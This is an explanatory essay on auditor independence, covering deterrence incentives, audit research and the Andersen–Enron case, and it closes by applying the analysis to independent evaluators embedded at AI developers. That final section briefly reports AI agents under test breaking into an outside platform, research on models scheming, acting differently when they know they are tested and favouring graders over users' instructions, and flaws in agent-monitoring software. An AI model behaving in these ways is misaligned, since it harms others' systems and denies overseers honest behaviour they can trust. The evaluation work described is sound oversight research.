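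Large clients may also be riskier to cover for. Reynolds and Francis point out that a bad audit of a prominent company attracts more publicity and larger lawsuits. They calculated in 2000 that a claim for a 10 percent fall in the market value of General Motors would have exceeded the yearly worldwide revenue of any of the five largest accounting firms. In the example, the auditor would report on its large client if the chance of exposure were at least 36 percent instead of 10 percent. Whether auditors are softer or harder on their large clients depends on how fast p, a and L rise with a client's size.

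### When auditors invest more in every client

Suppose that audits become more demanding, so that an auditor has to learn more about each client and its quasi-rent from every client doubles. Each client can now threaten it with a larger loss, but the other clients' income, which acts as the bond, has doubled too. If all quasi-rents grow by a factor k while the other penalties stay the same, the deterrence condition becomes

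k × [p × (q + a × R) − d × q] + p × L ≥ 0

The outcome depends on the sign of the expression in square brackets. The expression is positive if the auditor expects to lose more income from concealment than from reporting, and further investment then widens the gap. If it is negative, only other penalties can deter a false report, and further investment makes those penalties less adequate.

The next table shows the expected cost of concealment minus the expected cost of reporting, for auditors with equal clients and other penalties fixed at 2. A negative number means the auditor chooses concealment.

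| Quasi-rent from each client | 5 clients | 9 clients | 13 clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| 2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| 3 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 |

Client-specific investment strengthens deterrence when auditors have enough clients and weakens it when they have few. The auditor with thirteen clients becomes harder to corrupt as it invests, because a client would have to offer it a larger bribe. Investment does not change how easy the auditor with nine clients is to corrupt. The auditor with five is at first indifferent between reporting truthfully and falsely, and it reports falsely as soon as its quasi-rents grow. To keep it honest, penalties would have to rise along with the value of its clients.

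Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez find that if every client buys more consulting and other services from its auditor in the same proportion, the auditor is just as independent as before, because their inequality contains no fixed penalties. Arruñada (1999), in *The Provision of Non-Audit Services by Auditors*, likewise concluded that such services need not damage independence. However, extra purchases by a single client can weaken it. If one of nine equal clients buys enough consulting to double its value to the auditor, reporting on it has an expected cost of 1.0 and concealment only 0.6.

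*Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* (2018) found that auditors that charged more across their clients also delivered better audits, but an unusually high fee on a single engagement had no such link with quality. One explanation is that a general premium gives the auditor more to lose from a false report, while an extra payment from one client mainly increases the temptation to issue one. The paper instead explains the general premium as the price of greater assurance, and its result does not show which explanation is right.

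### Is exposure likely enough?

Fear of exposure does little to deter an auditor who is unlikely to be exposed. Concealment comes to light only when someone discovers the underlying problem and connects it to the auditor's conduct, and either may fail to happen. Kedia, Khan and Rajgopal (2018) report that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) charged the auditor in only 17 percent of cases where a misstatement was already public. They add that auditors are unlikely to have been complicit in every case, so the figure may understate the risk for those that were. The press and private lawsuits can also expose an auditor whom the SEC never charges.

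Even a small chance of exposure can give a large auditor reason to report. With the other illustrative values unchanged, the chance must be at least 1 percent if the auditor's largest client provides 1 percent of its quasi-rents, and at least 23 percent if that client provides 30 percent.

An auditor also seldom conceals a problem only once, because it must hide the problem again each year that it persists. A 10 percent chance of exposure each year becomes a 41 percent chance over five years. But deterrence is strongest before the first false report, because afterward the auditor has a new reason to keep concealing the problem: reporting it would reveal that the earlier report was false.

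Where exposure is unlikely, larger penalties could in principle make up for the lower risk. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez observe that this no longer works when the penalty is already the collapse of the firm, since no one can take more from an auditor than it has. They also report law professor John Coffee's view that audit quality fell in the 1990s partly because court decisions and a 1995 statute restricted investors' lawsuits, which reduced auditors' risk of being sued. On that account, p and L both fell, and the auditors' large client lists did not offset the decline.

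### Do other clients punish an exposed auditor?

When an auditor deceives one client's investors, its other clients care only because their own investors may stop believing the auditor's reports and charge more for capital. An honest company then has reason to pay for a new auditor whose reports investors still trust. The auditor's risk of losing other clients therefore depends on whether investors notice the deception and whether those clients need investors' trust.

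Some clients may need a credible audit less than others. *Weak Incentives for Audit Quality*, a study of audits of securities brokers and dealers, found that measures based on an auditor's clientele reflect the clients' preferences as well as the auditor's industry specialisation. Simunic and Stein's theory suggests how undemanding clients could sustain a lenient auditor. In it, an auditor's brand name stands for a certain level of credibility, and the auditor can earn rents whether that level is high or low. Fear of losing those rents gives the auditor a reason to keep supplying the level its clients expect, even if that level is low.

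Clients may also have no other auditor to switch to. Ascher (2008), in *The Audit Industry*, noted that only four firms in the world could audit the major global corporations, and that regulators seemed inhibited from penalising them severely. Such a firm earns a lot from other clients, so R is large, but concentration reduces both a and L. The auditor-size argument assumes that clients still have other auditors to choose from as a firm grows.

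Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez think that reputation alone cannot explain how auditors behave. If it worked as well as the theory suggests, they argue, the four largest firms would have lost many clients over recent scandals, such as KPMG's audits of the British contractor Carillion and PricewaterhouseCoopers' audits of the Indian technology company Satyam. They are not sure that any large firm has ever closed solely because it lost its reputation. Laventhol & Horvath, an American firm just below the top rank, closed after a savings and loan scandal because of the damages it had to pay.

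A modest reaction from other clients may still be enough to deter a false report. With the illustrative values, exposure has to cost an auditor the equivalent of four other clients, however many it has. That is half of the other clients for an auditor with nine equal clients, but only about 4 percent for one with a hundred. A client that stays but demands a lower fee also reduces the auditor's quasi-rent, so counting only lost clients understates the punishment.

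Companies do respond to some public information about auditors. Erinc (2021) found that companies involved in misreporting were less likely to dismiss auditors with good overall inspection results and more likely to dismiss auditors whose inspections had found deficiencies related to the companies' own misconduct. The second result is less reassuring, because a company may leave such an auditor to escape the regulator's attention rather than to get a better audit. The auditor loses the income either way, which is all the deterrence condition requires, but the client may then look for an auditor that attracts less notice.

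### Does the partner share the firm's interest?

A firm may have thousands of clients, but one partner in one office usually decides how to handle a problem. Reynolds and Francis found that no client of the five largest US accounting firms accounted for as much as 0.2 percent of the combined sales of its auditor's clients nationwide. Within the local office that issued the report, the average client accounted for about 8 percent of clients' combined sales. Offices had anywhere from one publicly listed client to more than a hundred.

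Sales are only a rough guide to quasi-rents, but they show how much the result depends on whether the firm or the office makes the decision. With the illustrative values for dismissal and client losses, a firm that earned 0.2 percent of its quasi-rents from a client would report if it saw a 1 in 500 chance of exposure. An office that earned 8 percent from the client and considered only its own income would report only if the chance were at least about 7 percent. If the client's share were 15 percent, which Australian guidance suggested as a rough limit on one client's share of an office's fees, the threshold would be 13 percent.

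The way a partner is paid can worsen the conflict further. Suppose a firm has 100 partners, each in charge of one client of equal value. Concealment has an expected cost to the firm of 5.05q, while reporting has an expected cost of only 0.5q. If the partners share all income equally, reporting is also the less costly choice for each of them.

Now suppose that each partner keeps 20 percent of the quasi-rent from his or her own client, and that all 100 partners share the remaining 80 percent equally. Each partner then has a stake of 20.8 percent in one client and 0.8 percent in each of the others. The partner's expected loss is 0.104q from reporting the problem and 0.060q from concealing it. The partner therefore does better by concealing it, although the firm's expected loss from concealment is ten times its expected loss from reporting.

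The partner's incentive switches when the personal share passes about 10 percent. Firm size hardly changes this limit, because in a larger firm each partner receives a smaller fraction of every additional client's income. Even with an unlimited number of partners and clients, the limit rises only to about 11 percent, the same as for an auditor working alone. As a firm grows, it therefore has more reason to want honest reports, but the partner who writes them may not.

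Arthur Andersen had about 2,300 audit clients when the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001. Coffee attributed the failure at Andersen to its Houston office's dependence on Enron, which was so heavy that he compared the office to a practice with one client. Gelter and Gurrea-Martínez add that Andersen's partners suffered financially when the firm failed, but typically continued their careers elsewhere.

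A firm can correct the problem by sharing income more evenly, or by having a partner with no stake in the client review the report. The law can also punish people directly, as in a 2005 criminal case over tax shelters, when prosecutors pursued individual KPMG partners and spared the firm. In the example with the 20 percent share, a personal penalty of 0.44q would be enough to make the partner report. If q is $440,000, as in the earlier example, the penalty is about $192,000, which is less than losing their licence would cost many professionals.

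An auditor who knowingly hides a material error commits fraud, and Simunic and Stein thought the threat of prison or losing the right to practise probably outweighs any concern about rents. If so, small auditors are no more likely than large ones to conceal a problem deliberately, and the auditor-size argument explains little. Their reasoning is persuasive for clear-cut fraud but weaker where the rules leave room for judgment, because a partner can give in to the client and later defend the decision as an honest opinion. The personal penalty is then small, so the expected loss of income matters again.

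### How heavily does the future weigh?

A client that dismisses its auditor over an adverse report usually does so soon, while a false report may take years to be exposed. If exposure comes after five years and the auditor discounts the future at 10 percent a year, a $1 million loss is equivalent to losing about $621,000 today. With the other illustrative values unchanged, it then takes 16 equal clients instead of nine to deter a false report. A partner who expects to retire in three years, or a firm that expects to close, may give the loss almost no weight.

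Klein and Leffler show how a known end date can remove a seller's incentive to supply high quality. In its last period, the seller has no future sales to protect, so it cheats. Buyers expect this and pay only for minimum quality. Honesty in the period before therefore can't earn the seller a higher price later, so it cheats then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so no one ever supplies high quality. This argument requires buyers to know a date after which the seller will certainly be gone. If they know only that it will close at some point, the prospect of further sales can still keep it honest.

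An audit firm has no fixed end date and can outlive all its partners. If part of a partner's pension depends on the firm's later income, or the firm can reclaim past bonuses, even a partner close to retirement has reason to protect the firm's reputation. These arrangements matter most in a small firm, where one partner's departure may end the business.

Klein and Leffler also assume that a cheating seller cannot return to the same industry under a new name. Individual auditors sometimes can, as when Andersen teams moved to new firms and kept their clients, so they may lose much less than their old firm does when it collapses. Future income from other clients deters such auditors only if those clients, or a licensing body, hold them responsible by name.

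## What studies of financial auditors find

Outsiders cannot see an auditor's quasi-rents, and they rarely learn what the auditor had found when it signed a report. Researchers therefore test the deterrence condition indirectly, by comparing how auditors treat clients of different importance. Auditors should be more lenient with valuable clients if they care more about keeping them than about being exposed. If they fear exposure more, they may be stricter with those clients, because a scandal at a large company does more damage. Finding no difference is harder to interpret, since both motives may be weak or they may cancel out.

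Most studies measure auditors' leniency in one of two ways. Some count how often auditors issue going-concern reports to companies in financial distress. Others use accruals, the difference between a company's reported profit and the cash it took in, which includes sales it has recorded but not yet been paid for. Researchers use a statistical model to predict each company's accruals from its sales growth and its property and equipment, and call the rest discretionary (or abnormal) accruals. Large discretionary accruals, positive or negative, suggest that managers shifted profit between years and that the auditor let them.

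### Firms, offices and partners

Reynolds and Francis examined 6,747 US companies audited by 499 local offices of the six largest accounting firms in 1996. Of these companies, 2,439 had made a loss or had negative cash flow from operations, and 224 of those received a going-concern report. Clients that were large relative to the rest of their auditor's office were more likely to receive one, after allowing for bankruptcy risk, debt and other differences. The effect was small and narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 5 percent level. Reynolds and Francis estimated that raising a client's share of the office by ten percentage points would raise an average distressed company's chance of a going-concern report from 9.2 to about 10.2 percent.

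Their evidence on accruals was stronger. Among 4,952 companies, a client whose share was ten percentage points higher had discretionary accruals that were smaller by about 0.4 percent of its assets. Average discretionary accruals were 8.7 percent of assets. When they measured each client against the whole national firm instead of the office, the link between a client's share and going-concern reports disappeared.

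However, their measure gives a dominant client little more weight than a small one. They calculated each client's share from the logarithm of its sales, because this closely tracks audit fees. If an office has one client with sales of $10 billion and nine with sales of $100 million each, the large client accounts for 92 percent of the combined sales but only about 13 percent on this measure, while each small client accounts for nearly 10 percent. The measure therefore mostly reflects how many clients an office has. The result held when they left out offices with fewer than three clients, but it is weak evidence about cases like Equity Funding, a US financial company that provided more than 40 percent of its auditor's fees before it collapsed in a fraud in 1973.

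Later studies used actual fees. *Auditor independence and fee dependence* (Craswell, Stokes and Laughton, 2002) studied Australia, where companies already had to disclose what they paid their auditors. It found that an auditor's reliance on a client's fees had no effect on whether it qualified its opinion, meaning that it stated a reservation about the accounts. This held whether reliance was measured for the national firm or the local office. *Client Importance, Non-audit Services, and Abnormal Accruals* (Chung and Kallapur, 2003) compared 1,871 US clients of the five largest audit firms. It measured each client's fees as a share of the firm's US revenue and of the office's estimated revenue. Neither measure was significantly linked to abnormal accruals, even among companies with weak governance or more opportunity to manipulate their profits.

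Li (2009), in *Does Client Importance Affect Auditor Independence at the Office Level?*, tested whether the share of an audit office's revenue that a distressed US company provided affected its chance of receiving a going-concern report. In 2001 the share made no difference. In 2003, after the Enron scandal and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened US regulation of auditors, companies that provided a larger share were more likely to receive a report. Kao, Li and Zhang, in *Did SOX influence the association between fee dependence and auditors' propensity to issue going-concern opinions?*, extended the data to 2011, found little association after 2003, and concluded that auditors had reacted temporarily to public scrutiny.

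Some office-level studies do find leniency. Krishnan and Hossain (2017), in *Do Audit Partners Succumb to Pressure from Important Clients?*, cite a British study by Ferguson and colleagues in which companies that mattered more to their audit office had larger discretionary accruals and more often had to correct their accounts. They also cite a study by Gaver and Paterson that found the opposite among American insurers. Financially weak insurers tend to set aside too little money for future claims, but those that were important to their audit office did this less.

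The partner in charge usually has the most to lose when a client leaves, and in Australia the partner's name appears on the report. Krishnan and Hossain used these names to study up to 17,245 company-years from 2003 to 2015. Companies that provided a larger share of their partner's fees were more likely to receive a going-concern report and had smaller discretionary accruals. When Krishnan and Hossain included the partner's share and the office's share together, only the partner's mattered. In a small part of the sample, however, important clients were more likely to just meet or narrowly beat an earnings benchmark, which can be a sign of manipulated profits. In *Client Importance and Audit Quality at the Individual Audit Partner, Office, and Firm Levels*, Hossain, Coulton and Wang (2023) also found stricter reporting for clients that provided more of a partner's audit fees.

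Chi and colleagues found that in Taiwan between 1990 and 2009, partners in smaller firms were lenient with important clients, while partners in the largest firms were not. The auditor-size argument predicts this difference, but it could also arise if large firms supervise their partners more closely.

| Dependence measured for | Stricter with important clients | No difference | More lenient |
|---|---|---|---|
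| National firm | | Reynolds and Francis; Craswell and colleagues; Chung and Kallapur | |
| Local office | Reynolds and Francis; Li (2003 data); Gaver and Paterson | Craswell and colleagues; Chung and Kallapur; Li (2001 data); Kao and colleagues (after 2003) | Ferguson and colleagues |
| Partner | Krishnan and Hossain; Hossain and colleagues | Chi and colleagues (largest firms) | Chi and colleagues (smaller firms) |

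Studies find effects in either direction from a client's importance only at the level of the office or the partner. Studies of whole firms cannot rule out leniency, because no client provides enough of a national firm's income for an effect to be detectable.

A larger client usually increases both the temptation and the fear of exposure, which makes them hard to separate. Hossain, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Networked Clients' Economic Importance on Audit Quality*, found a case in which the two can be partly separated. Some Australian partners audited several companies that shared a member of their audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit and influence the choice of auditor. A dispute at one company could therefore cost the partner the fees from the others as well. The more of a partner's income came from these other companies, the less likely the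 partner was to issue a first going-concern report, and the larger the discretionary accruals were.

Hossain and colleagues point out that if the audit of one company fails, the shareholders of the linked companies do not necessarily sue. The links therefore increase what the partner can lose by reporting a problem more than they increase the legal risk of concealing it. This is some of the best evidence that the temptation to conceal problems is real, and it suggests that the many findings of no difference may reflect opposing incentives that offset each other.

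### When the penalties change

Legal reforms offer another way to separate the two forces, because they can change the consequences of exposure. Chen, Wu and Sun (2011), in *Client Importance, Institutional Improvements, and Audit Quality in China*, studied individual auditors before and after legal and regulatory reforms that gave investors more protection. From 1995 to 2000, auditors were less likely to issue a modified opinion (anything other than a clean report) to their more important clients. From 2001 to 2004, they were more likely to. An analysis of regulators' sanctions supported both findings. The deterrence condition predicts this reversal when p (the chance of exposure) or L (the other penalties) rises enough, though other changes in China at the time may have contributed.

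The US Congress changed the law in the opposite direction in 1995 by restricting investors' lawsuits. *Three Essays in Audit Quality* (Zhang, 2011) describes two studies by Geiger and Raghunandan that compare audit reports before and after the change. Auditors were more likely to issue going-concern reports to distressed companies in 1992–93 than in either 1996–97 or 1999–2000. Among 383 companies that went bankrupt between 1991 and 1998, auditors also gave fewer warnings after the change. The second result is more informative because every company in that sample failed, so the decline cannot reflect only a drop in false alarms.

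Zhang also tested whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which increased auditors' legal risks, made them stricter. Before the act, the more important clients of smaller US auditors had slightly larger abnormal accruals, but not afterwards. This fits the theory, but the link before the act was significant only at the 10 percent level. When Zhang split the smaller auditors into two groups, neither group showed a significant link of this kind before the act. The act also made no detectable difference to going-concern reports, but the sample had only 38 first-time reports before the act and 62 after, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

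Penalties can deter an auditor only from conduct that outsiders might discover. In *Client importance and audit quality*, Chen, Li and Chi studied audit adjustments in China, which are corrections that an auditor requires before a company publishes its accounts and that outsiders do not normally see. They found that, on this measure, partners did worse audits for their more important clients. Auditors may therefore be strict in their published opinions but lenient on adjustments. The two Chinese studies do not prove this, since their results may also differ because of their samples or methods.

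### Consulting for audit clients

In the 1990s, accounting firms sold their audit clients more and more consulting, tax advice and computer systems. Critics feared that a client could reward or punish its auditor by giving or withholding this work, without the publicity of a dismissal. In September 2000, while the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering a ban, Francis, who held a professorship named after the accounting firm KPMG, sent it his paper with Reynolds. In his letter, he conceded that the paper was not about consulting, but argued that it showed no loss of objectivity when auditors depended on large clients.

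According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*, SEC rules adopted that November banned auditors from providing some services to audit clients, including bookkeeping, and required companies to disclose what they paid their auditors. Frankel, Johnson and Nelson, in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*, studied the first disclosures, from 3,074 nonfinancial companies in 2001. Companies with higher non-audit fees had larger discretionary accruals and more often reported profits that differed only slightly from forecasts. Companies with higher audit fees had smaller discretionary accruals and reported such profits less often. Investors also appeared to dislike high non-audit fees, which were associated with lower share values.

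DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) reached a different conclusion after studying 1,158 distressed companies from the same year. Zhang reports that they found no significant link between the share of a company's payments that went to non-audit services and its chance of receiving a going-concern report.

Both findings can be correct, because consulting fees could make auditors lenient on accruals without affecting their warnings about bankruptcy. An auditor that approves aggressive accruals can usually defend its decision as a matter of judgment, and investors may never notice. If it gives a clean report to a company that soon fails, investors have an obvious reason to sue. Zhang similarly argues that auditors are more willing to compromise on accruals than on going-concern reports, where the violation is more serious.

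Other studies do not follow this pattern. Chung and Kallapur found no significant link between accruals and the share of an auditor's revenue that came from a client's non-audit fees. Krishnan and Hossain found that in Australia a higher proportion of non-audit fees was associated with fewer going-concern reports and larger accruals. *Do Client Importance and Nonaudit Services Affect Audit Quality?* (Yang and Guan, 2006) examined 1,605 company-years in Taiwan from 2002 and 2003 and found no general link between non-audit services and abnormal accruals. But auditors were stricter with important clients, mainly by limiting attempts to inflate profits, and this effect was stronger than before the Enron scandal. Very large amounts of non-audit services seemed to weaken it.

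The findings conflict partly because researchers measure dependence differently. The ratio that DeFond and colleagues used measures how a client's fees are split between audit and other services, not how much the auditor depends on the client. A company that pays $50,000 for its audit and $50,000 for tax advice has the same ratio as one that pays $25 million for each. Chung and Kallapur compared the client's fees with the auditor's revenue, which is closer to the quantity in the deterrence condition.

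The Sarbanes-Oxley Act banned auditors from selling most non-audit services to their audit clients. Audit fees rose as consulting fees fell, so the ban did not necessarily make clients less valuable to their auditors. In Zhang's sample of distressed companies, a client's average share of its audit office's revenue rose from 5.2 percent before the act to 7.0 percent after it. A ban on consulting can remove a discreet way for clients to press their auditors, but a client can still threaten to change auditors.

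### Problems with the measures

None of these studies observes an auditor suppressing a problem it has found. Going-concern reports can be observed, but more reports do not always mean better audits, because an auditor that fears lawsuits may also warn about healthy companies. Restricting the sample to companies that later went bankrupt partly avoids this difficulty, but such samples are small. Zhang cites two such studies. One, of 92 bankrupt US companies, found no link between fees and going-concern reports. The other, of 49 bankrupt Australian companies, found fewer reports where non-audit fees were relatively high.

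Discretionary accruals are a cruder measure because anything that makes a company's accruals hard to predict, such as an unusual business, can look like manipulation. In Reynolds and Francis's main test, client importance and the other factors together explained only 7 percent of the variation in discretionary accruals. Researchers can still find a difference by averaging over thousands of companies, but they can learn little about any single audit from this measure.

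Clients and auditors also choose each other. An office that fears a scandal may refuse large clients with doubtful accounts. The large clients it keeps would then be unusually sound, and the results would make the office look strict with them even if it treated every client alike. In *Forced Audit Firm Change, Continued Partner-Client Relationship, and Financial Reporting Quality*, Chen, Su and Wu (2011) found that when Chinese companies had to change audit firms, those that manipulated their earnings more were more likely to follow their old partner to a new firm.

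Selection can also make good auditors look worse than they are. *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?* compared auditors' fees with later corrections to unaudited quarterly reports, and found that companies with less reliable reports tended to hire auditors that charged more. Krishnan and Hossain compare each company with itself over time, which accounts for lasting differences between companies but not for changes in a company's circumstances.

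Fees are also a flawed measure of a client's importance because they pay for work as well as profit. When a company gets into trouble, its auditor has to do more work and may charge more, so the company's share of the partner's fees can rise in the same year that a going-concern report becomes likely. A study could then find that partners are stricter with important clients even if importance had no effect on their decisions. Comparing a company with itself over time does not solve this.

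The results for linked companies could be biased in the opposite direction. A higher bill for the distressed company reduces the other companies' share of the partner's income, which could make dependence on those companies appear to be associated with fewer warnings. Hossain and colleagues found similar results when they used other measures of dependence and when they compared similar companies, but their result is still subject to this problem.

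Profit is a closer measure than fees of the quasi-rents in the theory. US audit firms do not publish their accounts, but larger British firms have to. In *Audit-Firm Profitability*, Chen, Elemes and colleagues (2022) studied 58 British firms from 2008 to 2020. More profitable firms issued qualified opinions more often, and their clients had smaller discretionary accruals and fewer corrections to their accounts. The link between profit and audit quality was generally stronger for more influential clients. Neither revenue nor costs alone consistently predicted quality.

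This fits the idea that future profits give an auditor something to protect, especially if partners share in the whole firm's income. But Chen and colleagues note that profitable firms can afford better staff and technology, which would help their auditors find more problems even if they were no more willing to report them.

### What auditors lose after exposure

The other half of the deterrence condition is what happens to an auditor after a failure becomes public. In the United States, a client's share price may fall after its auditor is disgraced simply because investors expect less compensation from the auditor if the client later fails. This is unlikely to explain much of a fall in Germany or Japan, where shareholders rarely sued auditors successfully, so those countries offer useful tests.

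KPMG audited ComROAD, a German vehicle-technology company that turned out in 2002 to have invented almost all its sales. Weber, Willenborg and Zhang (2008) found that the shares of KPMG's other German clients fell by about 3 percent more than expected around the main events of the scandal, and by more at companies that probably had a greater need for a credible audit. More clients than usual also dropped KPMG that year. Investors in KPMG's other clients therefore responded to the failure, as the auditor-size argument requires, although KPMG remained one of Germany's leading auditors.

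ChuoAoyama, the Japanese affiliate of PricewaterhouseCoopers, had approved fraudulent accounts at the cosmetics company Kanebo. In May 2006 the regulator ordered ChuoAoyama to suspend much of its audit business for two months. Skinner and Srinivasan (2012) found that about a quarter of its clients left, and that larger companies and those with better growth prospects were more likely to leave. The suspension also disrupted clients' audits, so the departures do not reflect only the damage to the firm's reputation. ChuoAoyama changed its name to Misuzu and closed in 2007 after a further scandal. PricewaterhouseCoopers had already set up a new Japanese firm, which took on some of ChuoAoyama's staff and clients.

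More recent evidence from the United States suggests a milder reaction. CUHK Business School's *Why do clients stay with embroiled audit firms?* describes research by Zhao Meiling, Cheng Mei and Paul Michas on companies whose audit office's reputation had been damaged. About 90 percent stayed. Zhao explains that the cost of changing auditors often exceeds the benefit. Companies that stayed issued 5 to 10 percent more forecasts of their own results, apparently to win back investors' trust. The extra forecasts reduced the damage to their share performance and sometimes offset it completely. Companies that left did not issue more forecasts.

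The switching costs that create quasi-rents also protect a discredited auditor. About 5 percent of US public companies change auditors in an ordinary year, so if the 90 percent figure covers one year, the scandal may have driven away only another 5 percent or so of clients. The next table shows the deterrence condition at different rates of client loss. It keeps the earlier illustrative values of a 10 percent chance of exposure and a 50 percent added chance of dismissal, and assumes no other penalties.

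| Share of other clients' value lost after exposure | Equal clients needed to deter concealment |
|---|---|
| 25 percent, as at ChuoAoyama | 17 |
| 10 percent | 41 |
| 5 percent | 81 |

A large national firm easily has enough clients in every row. The offices that Reynolds and Francis studied had an average of 13.5 listed clients, which is too few in every row if an office considers only the income from those clients. The calculation understates the punishment because it leaves out reduced fees from clients that stay and the loss of potential new clients. Reynolds and Francis cite a study by Wilson and Grimlund (1990), which found that offices whose audits the SEC had criticised were worse at keeping clients and winning new ones than the same firm's other offices. This local punishment deters especially well because it falls on the people who made the decision.

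### Arthur Andersen and Enron

Enron paid Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit in 2000 and $27 million for other services. The total was about 0.6 percent of Andersen's worldwide revenue. But Enron provided roughly 27 percent of the Houston office's audit fees from listed clients.

If these shares roughly match the shares of quasi-rents, the deterrence condition implies that the firm and the office had very different incentives. With the earlier values for dismissal and client losses, Andersen as a whole would have done better to report a serious problem if the chance of exposure was at least about 0.6 percent. An office concerned only with its own income would have reported it only if the chance was at least 21 percent.

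In February 2001, Andersen's senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client. They noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year and decided to keep it. Carl Bass, an in-house accounting specialist, had objected to some of Enron's methods, and the next month, after Enron complained, Andersen took him off matters involving the company. Andersen also allowed the partners who served a client to overrule such specialists, so the people who depended most on the client made the final decision.

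Enron corrected several years of accounts in November 2001 and filed for bankruptcy in December. Andersen then admitted that its staff had destroyed documents. Prosecutors charged the firm with obstruction of justice in March 2002, a jury convicted it in June, and it stopped auditing listed companies by the end of August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

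The case does refute a simple version of the auditor-size argument, in which having many clients is enough to keep an auditor honest. Andersen lost a business with more than $9 billion in yearly revenue after failing to stand up to a client that paid it $52 million a year.

But an auditor responds to the penalty it expects, and Andersen had little reason to expect this one. In June 2001 it had paid the SEC a fine of $7 million, less than two months of Enron's fees, over its audits of the rubbish-collection company Waste Management. No accounting firm of its size had closed because of a bad audit. The partners may also have persuaded themselves that Enron's accounting was defensible, in which case they would not have thought they were concealing anything. The failure is therefore compatible with the deterrence condition. It happened in an office that depended heavily on one client, inside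 a firm that let that office make the final decisions.

Andersen's collapse is weaker evidence that other clients punish a discredited auditor. Chaney and Philipich (2002) found that the shares of Andersen's other clients fell after it admitted destroying documents, and that shares of the Houston office's clients fell most. Nelson, Price and Rountree (2008) argued that other news on the same days could explain much of the fall. The criminal case, rather than the audit failure alone, destroyed the firm. Most clients were still with Andersen when prosecutors charged it, and many left only once its survival was in doubt.

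## How auditors of AI developers depend on them

Arthur Andersen depended on Enron for fees. Some organisations that examine AI developers charge no fee, but they need things that only a developer can provide, such as unreleased models, internal records and access to its offices. A developer that dislikes a report can withhold these next time, much as a company can replace its auditor.

Evaluators gained much deeper access in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform where developers share models. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same promise. Anthropic announced its first agreement that month, and OpenAI announced four on 16 November.

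### What an evaluator invests in one developer

Much of an evaluator's client-specific investment goes into learning how a developer's internal systems work. Between 21 July and 11 August, two nonprofits, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) and Redwood Research, each sent a researcher to OpenAI to examine the software that monitors its agents. METR measures what AI systems can do and how they misbehave, and Redwood Research studies how people could lose control of AI. The researchers could read internal code and documents and question some technical staff, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

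Little of what they learned about that code would help them at another developer. That knowledge may not stay useful for long at OpenAI either, because the company was already expanding the monitoring system while they studied it. A financial auditor's knowledge of a client can remain useful for years, but an evaluator has to keep renewing its knowledge, so an incumbent's head start over rivals may be short. That would limit the quasi-rent that comes from knowledge alone.

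Knowledge of a developer's training methods takes longer to build. Apollo Research studies whether AI models scheme, or covertly work against the people who train and use them. Its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists earlier joint work with OpenAI. They tested training intended to prevent scheming, examined how models behave when they know they are being tested, and found that models can come to favour a grader's preferences over a user's instructions as training proceeds. Apollo can use the general lessons at other developers, but not its familiarity with OpenAI's graders, records and staff.

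Tests are partly reusable. An evaluator can reuse the idea for a sabotage test with another developer, but it must adapt the test to each developer's tools and to models that nobody outside the company has used. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab that studies model behaviour, may bring in some of its own tools and tests. It can take those tools to its next client, but it cannot recover the time it spends fitting them to OpenAI's systems.

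Developers pay for most of the secure facilities. The METR and Redwood researchers worked under escort on OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises, and OpenAI will give Transluce's staff devices and a workspace. This saves the evaluators money but doesn't make them harder to replace, since OpenAI could give a successor the same desks and laptops.

The scarcest thing an evaluator contributes is its staff. Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, a total of 24 person-months. METR, another evaluator, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends, so Transluce cannot freely replace them once work begins. Developers also worry that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include cool-off periods. If these temporarily keep researchers from working with rival developers,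 the researchers become a client-specific investment.

### Access as a quasi-rent

An evaluator that charges nothing can still earn a quasi-rent from a developer. For one year, it is

quasi-rent = fee + other benefits that depend on access − avoidable cost

The other benefits may include grants from donors who want to support work inside leading companies, research that nobody could do from outside, and a reputation that attracts good staff. The next table compares the paid auditor from the earlier pricing example with an unpaid evaluator, again with invented figures.

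| Each year | Paid auditor | Unpaid evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Fee | $1,040,000 | $0 |
| Grants and other benefits that depend on access | $0 | $1,300,000 |
| Avoidable cost | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Loss if the client ends the relationship | $40,000 | $300,000 |

The unpaid evaluator has more than seven times as much to lose. Its willingness to work without a fee is a sign of this, because an organisation that spends $1 million a year examining a developer must think the access is worth at least that much.

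Free computing power adds to the quasi-rent only if the evaluator would still need it after the engagement ends. OpenAI will cover the computing costs of Transluce's pilot, but Transluce will no longer have those costs once the pilot ends. Letting an evaluator use a developer's products cheaply for other research does add to the quasi-rent, because the evaluator would have to replace that access if it lost the client.

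In a report quoted in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR acknowledged that it has an incentive to keep "a cordial relationship with AI companies" because it gets to work with unreleased models and use the companies' products without paying for all the computing power. METR added that it otherwise takes no payment from the companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods.

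An evaluator may want access mainly so that it can warn the public about what it finds. Access is then worth little if keeping it requires silence, so the usual theory exaggerates the temptation to hide problems. But such an evaluator could still soften one finding to protect its chance of making more important ones later. Suppose that each future assessment has a 10 percent chance of revealing an equally serious problem. The evaluator would need more than ten assessments to expect to find more than the one problem it hid. It would also have to report what it found, and if it hides each problem to protect later work, it never issues the warnings that were its reason for keeping access.

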